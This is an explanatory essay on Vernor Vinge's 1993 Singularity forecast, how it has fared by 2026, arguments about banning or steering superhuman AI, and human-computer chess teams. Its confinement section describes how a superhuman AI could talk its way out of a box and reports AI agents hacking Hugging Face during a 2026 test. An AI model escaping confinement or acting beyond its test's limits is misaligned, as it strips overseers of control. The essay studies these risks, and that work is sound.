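# Vernor Vinge's 1993 Singularity essay and whether the Singularity can be avoided or steered

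## What did Vinge claim in 1993, and how has his forecast fared?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones, followed by change so fast and strange that people's ways of predicting the future stop working. The term in this sense comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He set out the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on March 30 and 31, 1993. A slightly changed version ran that winter in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence was about thirty years away and that the human era would end soon after. He did not think anyone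 could prevent the Singularity if it was possible at all, but he hoped that people might influence how it began.

Vinge acknowledged his forerunners. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. The British statistician I. J. Good came closer to Vinge's idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Vinge objected that Good had not pursued the disturbing consequence that such a machine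 would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge himself first used the word "singularity" on a panel in 1982. He used it again in a short column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which is the earliest use recorded in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry. The column compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. As a novelist, he also complained that writers who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

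### What he meant by the word

Vinge defined the Singularity by its cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and its effect, the failure of existing models of the future. The cause mattered more to him because he thought that without superhuman minds, even very rapid invention would only produce riches that nobody properly absorbed.

The name "Singularity" has misled people. After the economist Robin Hanson gathered critical commentaries on the idea in 1998, Vinge replied that nothing need become infinite. He had borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it can mean a point at which a smooth, simple model breaks down and a more complicated one is needed. He also reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that progress after that point would be qualitatively harder to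 understand than any earlier advance. These claims are much more modest than announcing the end of the human era.

Vinge wavered over how hard it would be to imagine events after the Singularity. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he wrote that they are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. Yet in his 1998 replies he had already conceded some ground to Hanson, who argued that a human-level mind could grasp higher ones at least in outline. Vinge still leaned towards the view that it could not, but he had come to find it plausible that a superhuman's conscious, deciding part would be not much deeper than a person and would draw on an enormously more capable unconscious, so that the superhuman would seem like someone with extraordinarily good intuition.

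### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge's 1993 essay describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up" with minds better than ours. Large networks and their users might together wake up as a single superhuman entity. The interface between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge saw this variety as another reason for confidence, since one route could succeed if another failed.

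This reason is weaker than it looks because all the routes depend on better computer hardware. The first three do so directly, and the biological route does so indirectly, as Vinge added in 2003 comments that are interleaved with the original text in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). His forecast therefore rested largely on one trend, the remarkably steady improvement of hardware over decades. He expected that if this continued, machines would match the raw processing power of a brain. Machines with human-level minds would follow after some delay, because the software would involve many false starts. He thought it would then be only a short step to minds better than human.

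Vinge argues for what happens next by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because selection has to test each variation in the world. Humans can ask "what if?" and reject bad options in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. It could also work on making more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last. The analogy gives little support to this second step, which is Good's intelligence explosion, because people have not so far used their faster thinking to redesign their own brains.

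Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality running very fast. His example runs a million times faster than its keepers, so it lives through a year in about 32 seconds of their time. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind that differs in kind from a human one. He could not say exactly what it would be like, but he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at high speed and consider whether a thousand years of dog life would ever add up to a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after a Singularity.

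### How fast, and how bad

The 1993 essay has no fixed terms for how fast the change would happen. Vinge wrote that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. In his 2003 comments, a "hard takeoff" takes a few hundred hours and a "soft takeoff" takes decades, perhaps more than a century. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, shortened the hard takeoff to under 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs, and the soft takeoff to years. By 2008 he described a scenario in which a research group's experiment transforms the world "in just a matter of hours", in a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduced. As evidence he cited the Slammer worm, malicious software that had spread across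 the internet very quickly, and again the rise of humans among the animals. Neither is strong evidence about machine minds, and he offered them only as grounds for taking the possibility seriously.

Vinge cared whether the takeoff was soft or hard because a soft one leaves time to plan, while a hard one is more like an avalanche. At a public talk in 2007, the host, Stewart Brand, asked him how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. Vinge answered "About four hours," according to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007).

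In 1993 Vinge named human extinction as a possible outcome and suggested that it might not be the most frightening one. He asked readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He thought a posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, embedded in devices or doing the lower-level work of a larger intelligence. Some might only process signals. Others might be quite humanlike, but so single-mindedly devoted to their task that today they would be put in a psychiatric hospital. These creatures might be the closest thing left to present-day humans. He also described a best case, in which people become their own successors and live as long as they like. He found this disorienting too, because a mind that keeps growing forever eventually has little in common with the person it started as.

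### Two dates

Vinge made two forecasts in the essay. In the abstract, he wrote that within thirty years, so by 2023, people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence. In the body, he wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence to be created during the next thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge added specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." People often conflate the two forecasts and quote the essay as predicting the Singularity by 2023.

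He attached no probability to the window, but he stuck to it. He called it reasonable in the 2003 comments. In *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he again stood by 2030, provided that no catastrophe intervened. Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that things were on schedule and that the Singularity remained the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. The 1993 forecast made no exception for catastrophes, but he was adding one in his talks by 2005. In the 2007 talk, he called many catastrophes plausible, including nuclear war.

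### How it might fail to happen

Vinge gave his doubters some room in 1993. He cited two philosophical arguments against thinking machines: John Searle's, that a program which shuffles symbols by rule does not thereby understand anything, and Roger Penrose's, that human thought involves something no algorithm can reproduce. (He treated them as equally threatening to his forecast, which seems wrong. Searle's argument, if sound, denies machines understanding, but a machine without understanding might still outperform people.)

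The more practical doubt concerned hardware. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants broadly agreed that minds could exist outside biology, but disagreed about the brain's computing power. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally assume, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years, until around 2007. Closing the larger one takes about 50 years, until the 2040s, which is outside Vinge's window even if the doubling never slows.

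Vinge thought that if the Singularity could not happen, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and engineers would be unable to automate the design work. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

By 1998 Vinge had a better objection to his own forecast, that people might get the hardware and still fail to organise it into anything superhuman. In 2003 he called this the strongest argument against the Singularity. He expressed it as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best that software can do grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that power doubles every two years, the best that software can do rises by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what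 people can do with it. A thousandfold improvement in hardware produces about ten of these equal increases. Vinge admitted that as a law it was "a bungle", because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

In *Singularity*, a message from September 1998, Vinge (1998) ranked the possibilities as if he were betting on them, an exercise he called foolish. He put first a very hard takeoff arising from "fine-grained distribution", meaning vast numbers of small networked processors. He ranked second the possibility of no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage software complexity. Intelligence amplification (raising human abilities with machines) tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as one superorganism, which Vinge expected to arrive gently. The four do not include a self-contained artificial intelligence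 built as such in a laboratory, although elsewhere in the message Vinge gave AI a high chance of a hard takeoff.

Vinge's 2007 talk gives his fullest list of symptoms of the failure case, which he named the "Age of Failed Dreams". Writing software remains a branch of engineering. Projects that try to exploit new hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide the failures. Large attempts at total automation also fail. Buyers then stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law ends before reaching any physical limit. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage stagnates last, so the world has superb home entertainment and huge databases that nobody can properly exploit. Vinge pictures old nerds in retirement homes in 2040 asking what happened to the Singularity.

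### The forecast in December 2026

That world has not appeared. In 1998, Vinge had offered a different sign, saying that the Singularity was probably coming if the most powerful systems began to get their performance from nondeterministic, biological methods. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) was more specific. He listed neural networks, and programming as a kind of training or teaching, among the features of software close to a Singularity. This is his best prediction, because the leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. His timing was a little early, since he had suggested ten or fifteen years from 1998.

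Murphy's Counterpoint has not fared well either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour on largely software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Under a logarithmic law, one would expect steady increments rather than doublings. This evidence is not conclusive, because it takes task length as the measure of effectiveness, and Vinge never chose a measure.

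In the same evaluation, however, the longest horizons are for tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use rewards to improve a model where success is easy to check. Success is harder to check in choosing a research direction, which machines would need to be able to do for a runaway to occur.

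There is now direct evidence about the runaway itself, although outsiders can see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the details. A small METR team spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about fifteen employees. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Vinge's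 claim that progress would come to include machines making more intelligent machines looks partly borne out, but a doubling of pace is still far from an explosion, and human researchers are still involved.

He expected automation to climb into higher and higher kinds of work, and in mathematics it has climbed very high. On December 2, 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. In a finite number of dimensions (two or more), every linear transformation of a complex space maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in infinite dimensions, namely whether every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no, by constructing an operator that does not.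 An internal model found the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

The evidence on employment is less clear. Vinge's sign was lasting technological unemployment, and in 1998 he excluded jobs that merely move to new sectors. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, mostly through reduced hiring rather than layoffs. But the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, and the report names AI only as a possible cause. By Vinge's own test the sign has not appeared, though the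 white-collar decline might develop into it.

The arrival of minds better than ours across the board is the part of the forecast that has most clearly not come true. In his later talks Vinge described the Singularity as the creation of beings that surpass people in *every* intellectual and creative dimension, and present models still get easy things wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors. These gaps are narrow by the standards of 2008, when the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote in *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report, *The Singularity*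 (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), that no machine came close to giving a concise description of a picture. A model can still have these gaps and solve a famous problem in operator theory.

The hard takeoff, which he had ranked first, has not happened either. Progress so far has taken years, and outsiders have been able to follow much of it in published measurements. That is closer to the soft takeoff he said he hoped for, although a sudden change could still come later.

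In its simplest form, Vinge's forecast was that a superhuman mind would be created within thirty years, and that deadline passed in March 2023 without one. It is harder to judge whether the means to create one existed by then. If developers succeed by scaling up methods they already had in 2023, someone will be able to say that the means existed on time, but nobody could have shown it then. Vinge's window to 2030 has four years left. If METR's doubling time held until the window closed, the time horizon would pass 150 working years. But Vinge told the programmers at USENIX in 2005 not to accept "a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", and this one covers only tasks whose answers someone can check.

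## Can the creation of superhuman intelligence be prevented?

Vinge accepted that the Singularity might prove impossible, but wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress towards it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it.

Vinge argues briefly that every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic edge over rivals. This edge is so attractive, he says, that somebody will always want it. A country that forbids the advance, by law or by custom, therefore only makes sure that someone else gets it first.

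This is a good argument that a ban by one country acting alone will fail, but it doesn't support Vinge's much stronger claim about frightened governments. If every government forbids the work and means it, the "someone else" has to be a group that hides from all of them or a government that breaks its word despite its fear. Either could happen, but Vinge gives no reason to think that one of them must. He also considers only the advantage of having the machine, though a government in deadly fear presumably expects harm as well.

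One point in Vinge's favour is that the advantage from better machines comes in small steps. A state decides whether to take each useful improvement as it comes, rather than choosing once between superhuman machines and none. The first dangerous improvement may look much like the safe ones before it.

### A race between two states

A simple game with made-up numbers illustrates Vinge's argument. Two states each choose whether to race for superhuman intelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

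Suppose that any race, whether one state runs or both do, carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both states with −10. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*, on average. If the other state holds back, holding back too is worth 3, which is better than racing once *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%. If the other state races, racing is worth 2 − 12*p* and holding back is worth 1 − 11*p*, so racing is still better for any *p* below 1.

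| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe | 3 each | 4 to the racer, 1 to the other | 2 each |
| *p* = 0.2 | 3 each | 1.2 to the racer, −1.2 to the other | −0.4 each |

At *p* = 0.2 the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is at least (1 − *p*)/13*p*, which is about 31% when *p* is 0.2 and 69% when *p* is 0.1. The outcome therefore depends on trust and on verification (whether each state can check what the other is doing), neither of which Vinge discusses. It also depends on whether both states believe the danger is real, since a government that puts *p* at 5% will race regardless. But Vinge's strong claim assumes that every government believes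 this, and in that case racing is no longer the best choice against a rival that holds back.

The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but Vinge gave a reason to doubt this in his 1998 replies. He imagined two nations with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. They spy on each other with ever better technology until the race is in its final hours, "where very big chances are taken". He thought a hard takeoff during an arms race was one of the few really deadly developments, and that it might cause human extinction.

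If Vinge was right about arms races, two racers are more dangerous than one. Suppose *p* is 0.1 when one state races and 0.2 when both do. Joining a race is then worth −0.4 and staying out is worth −0.1, so a state does better to stay out even if the other is already racing. Vinge's warning about arms races therefore weakens his claim that nobody can stop an arms race, at least among governments that believe the warning.

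Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, reached similar results with her own games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The simplest relevant game sets the chance of doom at 50% if anyone builds the AI, and each player should do whatever the other does. In a more elaborate model, players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each player's safety work also helps the rival. In one example, a player does best by putting everything into safety and losing the race, even though unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival is putting everything into speed. This is because a rival winning with half-safe AI is better than anyone winning with unsafe AI. Grace doubts that these models are very good, and the answers change with the numbers. Still, the claim that competition makes the outcome inevitable fails because racing isn't the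 right choice across most plausible numbers.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that machines far more intelligent than people would arrive within centuries unless a "defeater" prevented it. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, meaning that people lose the wish to build such machines or somebody actively stops them. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he was unsure that active prevention could last indefinitely. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, they broadly agreed that their government would not try to stop the work, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Their reasoning holds if the other side would race, as they assumed. Shulman (2011), then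 at the Singularity Institute, likewise argued that an arms race could work against motivational defeaters, since a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage.

### Technologies that people have held back

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for stopping. In his essay for *Wired* (2000), he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves. He rejected defensive shields and escape into space as solutions. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

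Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally because it concluded that they would be hard to create but easy for others to copy, and that it would be safer if it never developed them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The precedent is real, but less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years afterwards. The American decision survived because it didn't depend on what other countries did, but few governments think they would be safer without advanced AI if their rivals had it.

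Joy knew that verification would be the hard part. Nuclear weapons were comparatively easy to monitor, because tests are conspicuous and inspectors can measure radioactivity. The newer technologies are mostly commercial, and he observed that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes less distinguishable from legitimate work. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, in cyberspace as well as in laboratories, and scientists willing to blow the whistle on their employers. He expected strong resistance from people concerned about privacy and companies protecting their secrets. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the developments were inevitable, and in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

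Grace lists more technologies that people slowed down out of caution or ethical concern. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organised a moratorium on some early recombinant DNA experiments, and the guidelines that followed prohibited certain ones. Without an explicit agreement, countries with very different cultures have largely avoided cloning or genetically modifying humans, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

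These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence about superhuman machines, because cloning people does not give a country a decisive military lead. Several were also only delays. The vaccine trials eventually resumed, for example, and Vinge could accept any number of delays as long as progress continued in the end. A delay might still give people time to make the machines safer.

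Vinge later allowed for a few exceptions, saying in a 2008 interview that successful suppression of a technology is "almost always impossible" (published by David Orban in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, 2024). In 1993 he had worried that a ban would hand the technology to someone else. By 2008 he thought a ban would leave it with certain elites or the military, and leave the planning to "self-appointed experts who are often self-selected for incompetence". He had made a related point earlier, telling an audience that nobody could ban secret military research into raising human intelligence (Vinge, 2005).

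Leaving a technology to a few militaries can be better than letting everyone have it, which is roughly the aim of nuclear non-proliferation. But the comparison fails if a single secret project could start runaway growth in machine intelligence. In that case, a ban that exempted the military would remove outside scrutiny from the most dangerous work.

### Proposals for a ban

Joy wanted to give up large parts of several fields, but campaigners now ask for something narrower. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the development "will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's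 launch on October 22 of that year and named the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signers. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

The statement does not address enforcement. Its stated purpose is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. That makes sense if each side will hold back only when it expects the other to, although a government can learn very little from a petition about what another government will do.

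In September 2026 two American legislators, Sanders and Casar, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The regulator would be a Cabinet-level department, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

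The bill shows how hard it is to define which systems to ban. Its definition covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower threshold than the one in the 2025 statement. Models already on sale might well meet it. Vinge's objection also applies, because the ban would bind American developers while others continued. The sponsors try to address this by committing the United States to seek international agreements, and to use export controls and other policies to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

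Other governments are divided. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a ban that month, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At the United Nations a week later, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to enforce licensing and halt work on AI that improves itself. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another "warning shot".

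None of this amounts to a treaty. It also does not test Vinge's strong claim, which applies only if every government is afraid, because the government that oversees several of the leading AI companies has refused even to join a common scheme.

### Restraint and racing in 2026

Two events in 2026 indicate that a state can take leading AI models off the market and that a company can give up a release despite commercial competition. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether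 a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters, 2026).

But Anthropic's models were available again in under three weeks, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Both episodes also concerned the release of models, while Vinge was writing about the creation of superhuman intelligence. A company that keeps a model from its customers can still use it in its own research, which is where runaway growth in intelligence would start.

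Other events fit Vinge's argument better. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the organisers of a public statement against the company later criticised it for doing so, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). If a ban by one country fails because others carry on, a pause by one company should fail for the same reason.

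Companies might escape this by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such talks. A government could remove this obstacle by granting a waiver or by imposing the slowdown itself.

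### Confinement and built-in rules

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligence was coming soon and was a threat. But he argued that people could contain it with physical barriers or rules, and examine its results before using them.

Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free. This prisoner is only weakly superhuman, and a strongly superhuman mind would presumably escape even more easily.

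In the thought experiment, Vinge assumes without argument that the machine wants to get out. His point about advice does not depend on this assumption. People would build such a machine to act on its advice, and if they could not fully follow its reasoning, they could not be sure what acting on that advice would do.

Chalmers reached much the same conclusion about a "leakproof singularity", in which the machine runs in a simulated world cut off from ours. He argued that a perfect seal would be pointless, because people must observe the machine to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe can influence them. The machine could also promise to cure diseases and end poverty, and its keepers might then choose to release it. But Chalmers thought confinement could be worthwhile for early systems, before they became far more capable than their keepers. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he added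 that somebody would probably produce an unconfined system eventually, so it would be better if the first one were benign.

Even early AI systems have proved hard to confine. Aguirre reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, during a test that OpenAI was running. These agents were far less capable than the superhuman intelligence Vinge imagined confining. The incident could mean that confinement is as hopeless as he thought, or only that the test environment was badly secured. Either way, it is evidence against relying on confinement as companies now practise it.

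The other option is to build rules into the machine's mind, as Isaac Asimov did with the robots in his fiction. Vinge found the idea wonderful, but he expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would lead people to favour the more dangerous kind. Chalmers made a similar objection to an "AI Nanny", a proposed machine that would stop anyone from building more advanced ones until people understood the risks. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary machine of equal intelligence, so he expected that somebody would have an ordinary machine one level better by the time the nanny was ready.

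The market offers a partial test of Vinge's reasoning, which implies that a restricted model should struggle. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranked Fable first among models. Most customers lose little when a model refuses dangerous requests in two fields, and a company has its own reasons to avoid helping criminals.

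However, some specialists want the less restricted version, which is a small sign of the demand Vinge expected. Safety requirements can also delay a developer even when they barely reduce what the product can do. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A rival with looser requirements could use that time to get ahead. Fable's safeguards also restrict what people can get from the model in only two subjects. Vinge had in mind rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe in everything it did, and no company has yet had to sell a machine under such rules.

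## Would making people smarter be a safer route?

Vinge thought nobody could stop the Singularity, but that people might still influence it. He compared it to an avalanche, since small things can set off even the largest one. People are setting this one off, so they can choose the initial conditions and perhaps make the result less hostile. He admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. That is a serious weakness, because someone who starts an avalanche can choose the time and the slope but has little control over where the snow goes.

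Vinge examined intelligence amplification (IA) at length as a way to steer the Singularity, and he defined it broadly. He thought every improvement in how people find information or pass it on was a small gain over natural intelligence, and that most of the developers responsible did not see their work that way. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

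Vinge thought IA was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He argued that researchers building a mind from scratch must first work out what people are, and then build machines that are all of that. In humans, he wrote, evolution has already solved the hardest development problems, so IA only has to build on something that works. But starting with a working brain does not mean researchers know how to extend it. AI developers have also avoided the step he thought so hard, since they train neural networks without first working out what people are.

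Vinge did not want AI research ignored or its funding cut, because he expected AI and work on amplifying human intelligence to help each other. He wanted people to recognise that research on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI and potentially as wild, and he listed projects that would then seem especially significant. One was to free computer users from sitting in front of a machine in one spot. He noted that this already made commercial sense, and smartphones have since achieved it almost completely. His other projects have had more mixed results.

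### Chess teams

Vinge wanted some chess tournaments to admit human-computer teams. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better". Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue the year before, tried something similar in León, Spain, in June 1998 and called it Advanced Chess. He and Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game and a computer running a chess engine, and they drew their six-game match 3–3.

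From 2005, "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any mixture of people and machines. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, rated 1685 and 1398, won the first one using four engines on three ordinary computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat a grandmaster and his strong partner, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some of the grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher than the amateurs. Under the standard Elo formula, a player 1,000 points weaker should score about 0.3% of the available points in unaided play. The amateurs can hardly have won through their own understanding of chess, so they must have been very good at running the machines.

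Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-machine teams, known as centaurs, consistently took first place in eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although the programs were already superhuman. To study how this could happen, they simulated a centaur by pairing Maia, a program that imitates strong human amateurs, with Leela, which learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between them.

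When the partners were nearly equal in strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a common opponent and Leela alone scored 0.35 (a win counts 1 and a draw ½). A manager trained only on game results raised the team's score to 0.54. A powerful chess engine reached only 0.50 as manager, perhaps because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. An "oracle" that could simulate both partners and the opponent reached 0.80. When Leela became much stronger than Maia, the team no longer outscored Leela alone under either practical manager. The oracle still found moves of Maia's worth playing, but the practical managers could not tell when to play them. The oracle's score somewhat overstates what a team could achieve, since no real player can foresee the opponent's replies.

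Real tournaments had similar results. In a 2017 freestyle event, an engine finished first and the best centaur came third. Correspondence chess provides the fullest record, because players have days for each move and the rules generally allow engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between top-rated players are draws and names engines as a primary cause. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, gives a draw rate of about 98% for many tournaments.

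Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* what was left for a person to do. In 2017 he won a game with a prepared move that at first glance seems to lose a piece. He had the idea, and a computer confirmed it. He thinks the newer neural engines have removed most such chances. In the championship he won only two more games than he lost, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. The main hope he still sees is very slow manoeuvring, beyond the distance an engine looks ahead. In one game he spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance a pawn, then had to abandon the plan because it would have run into the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

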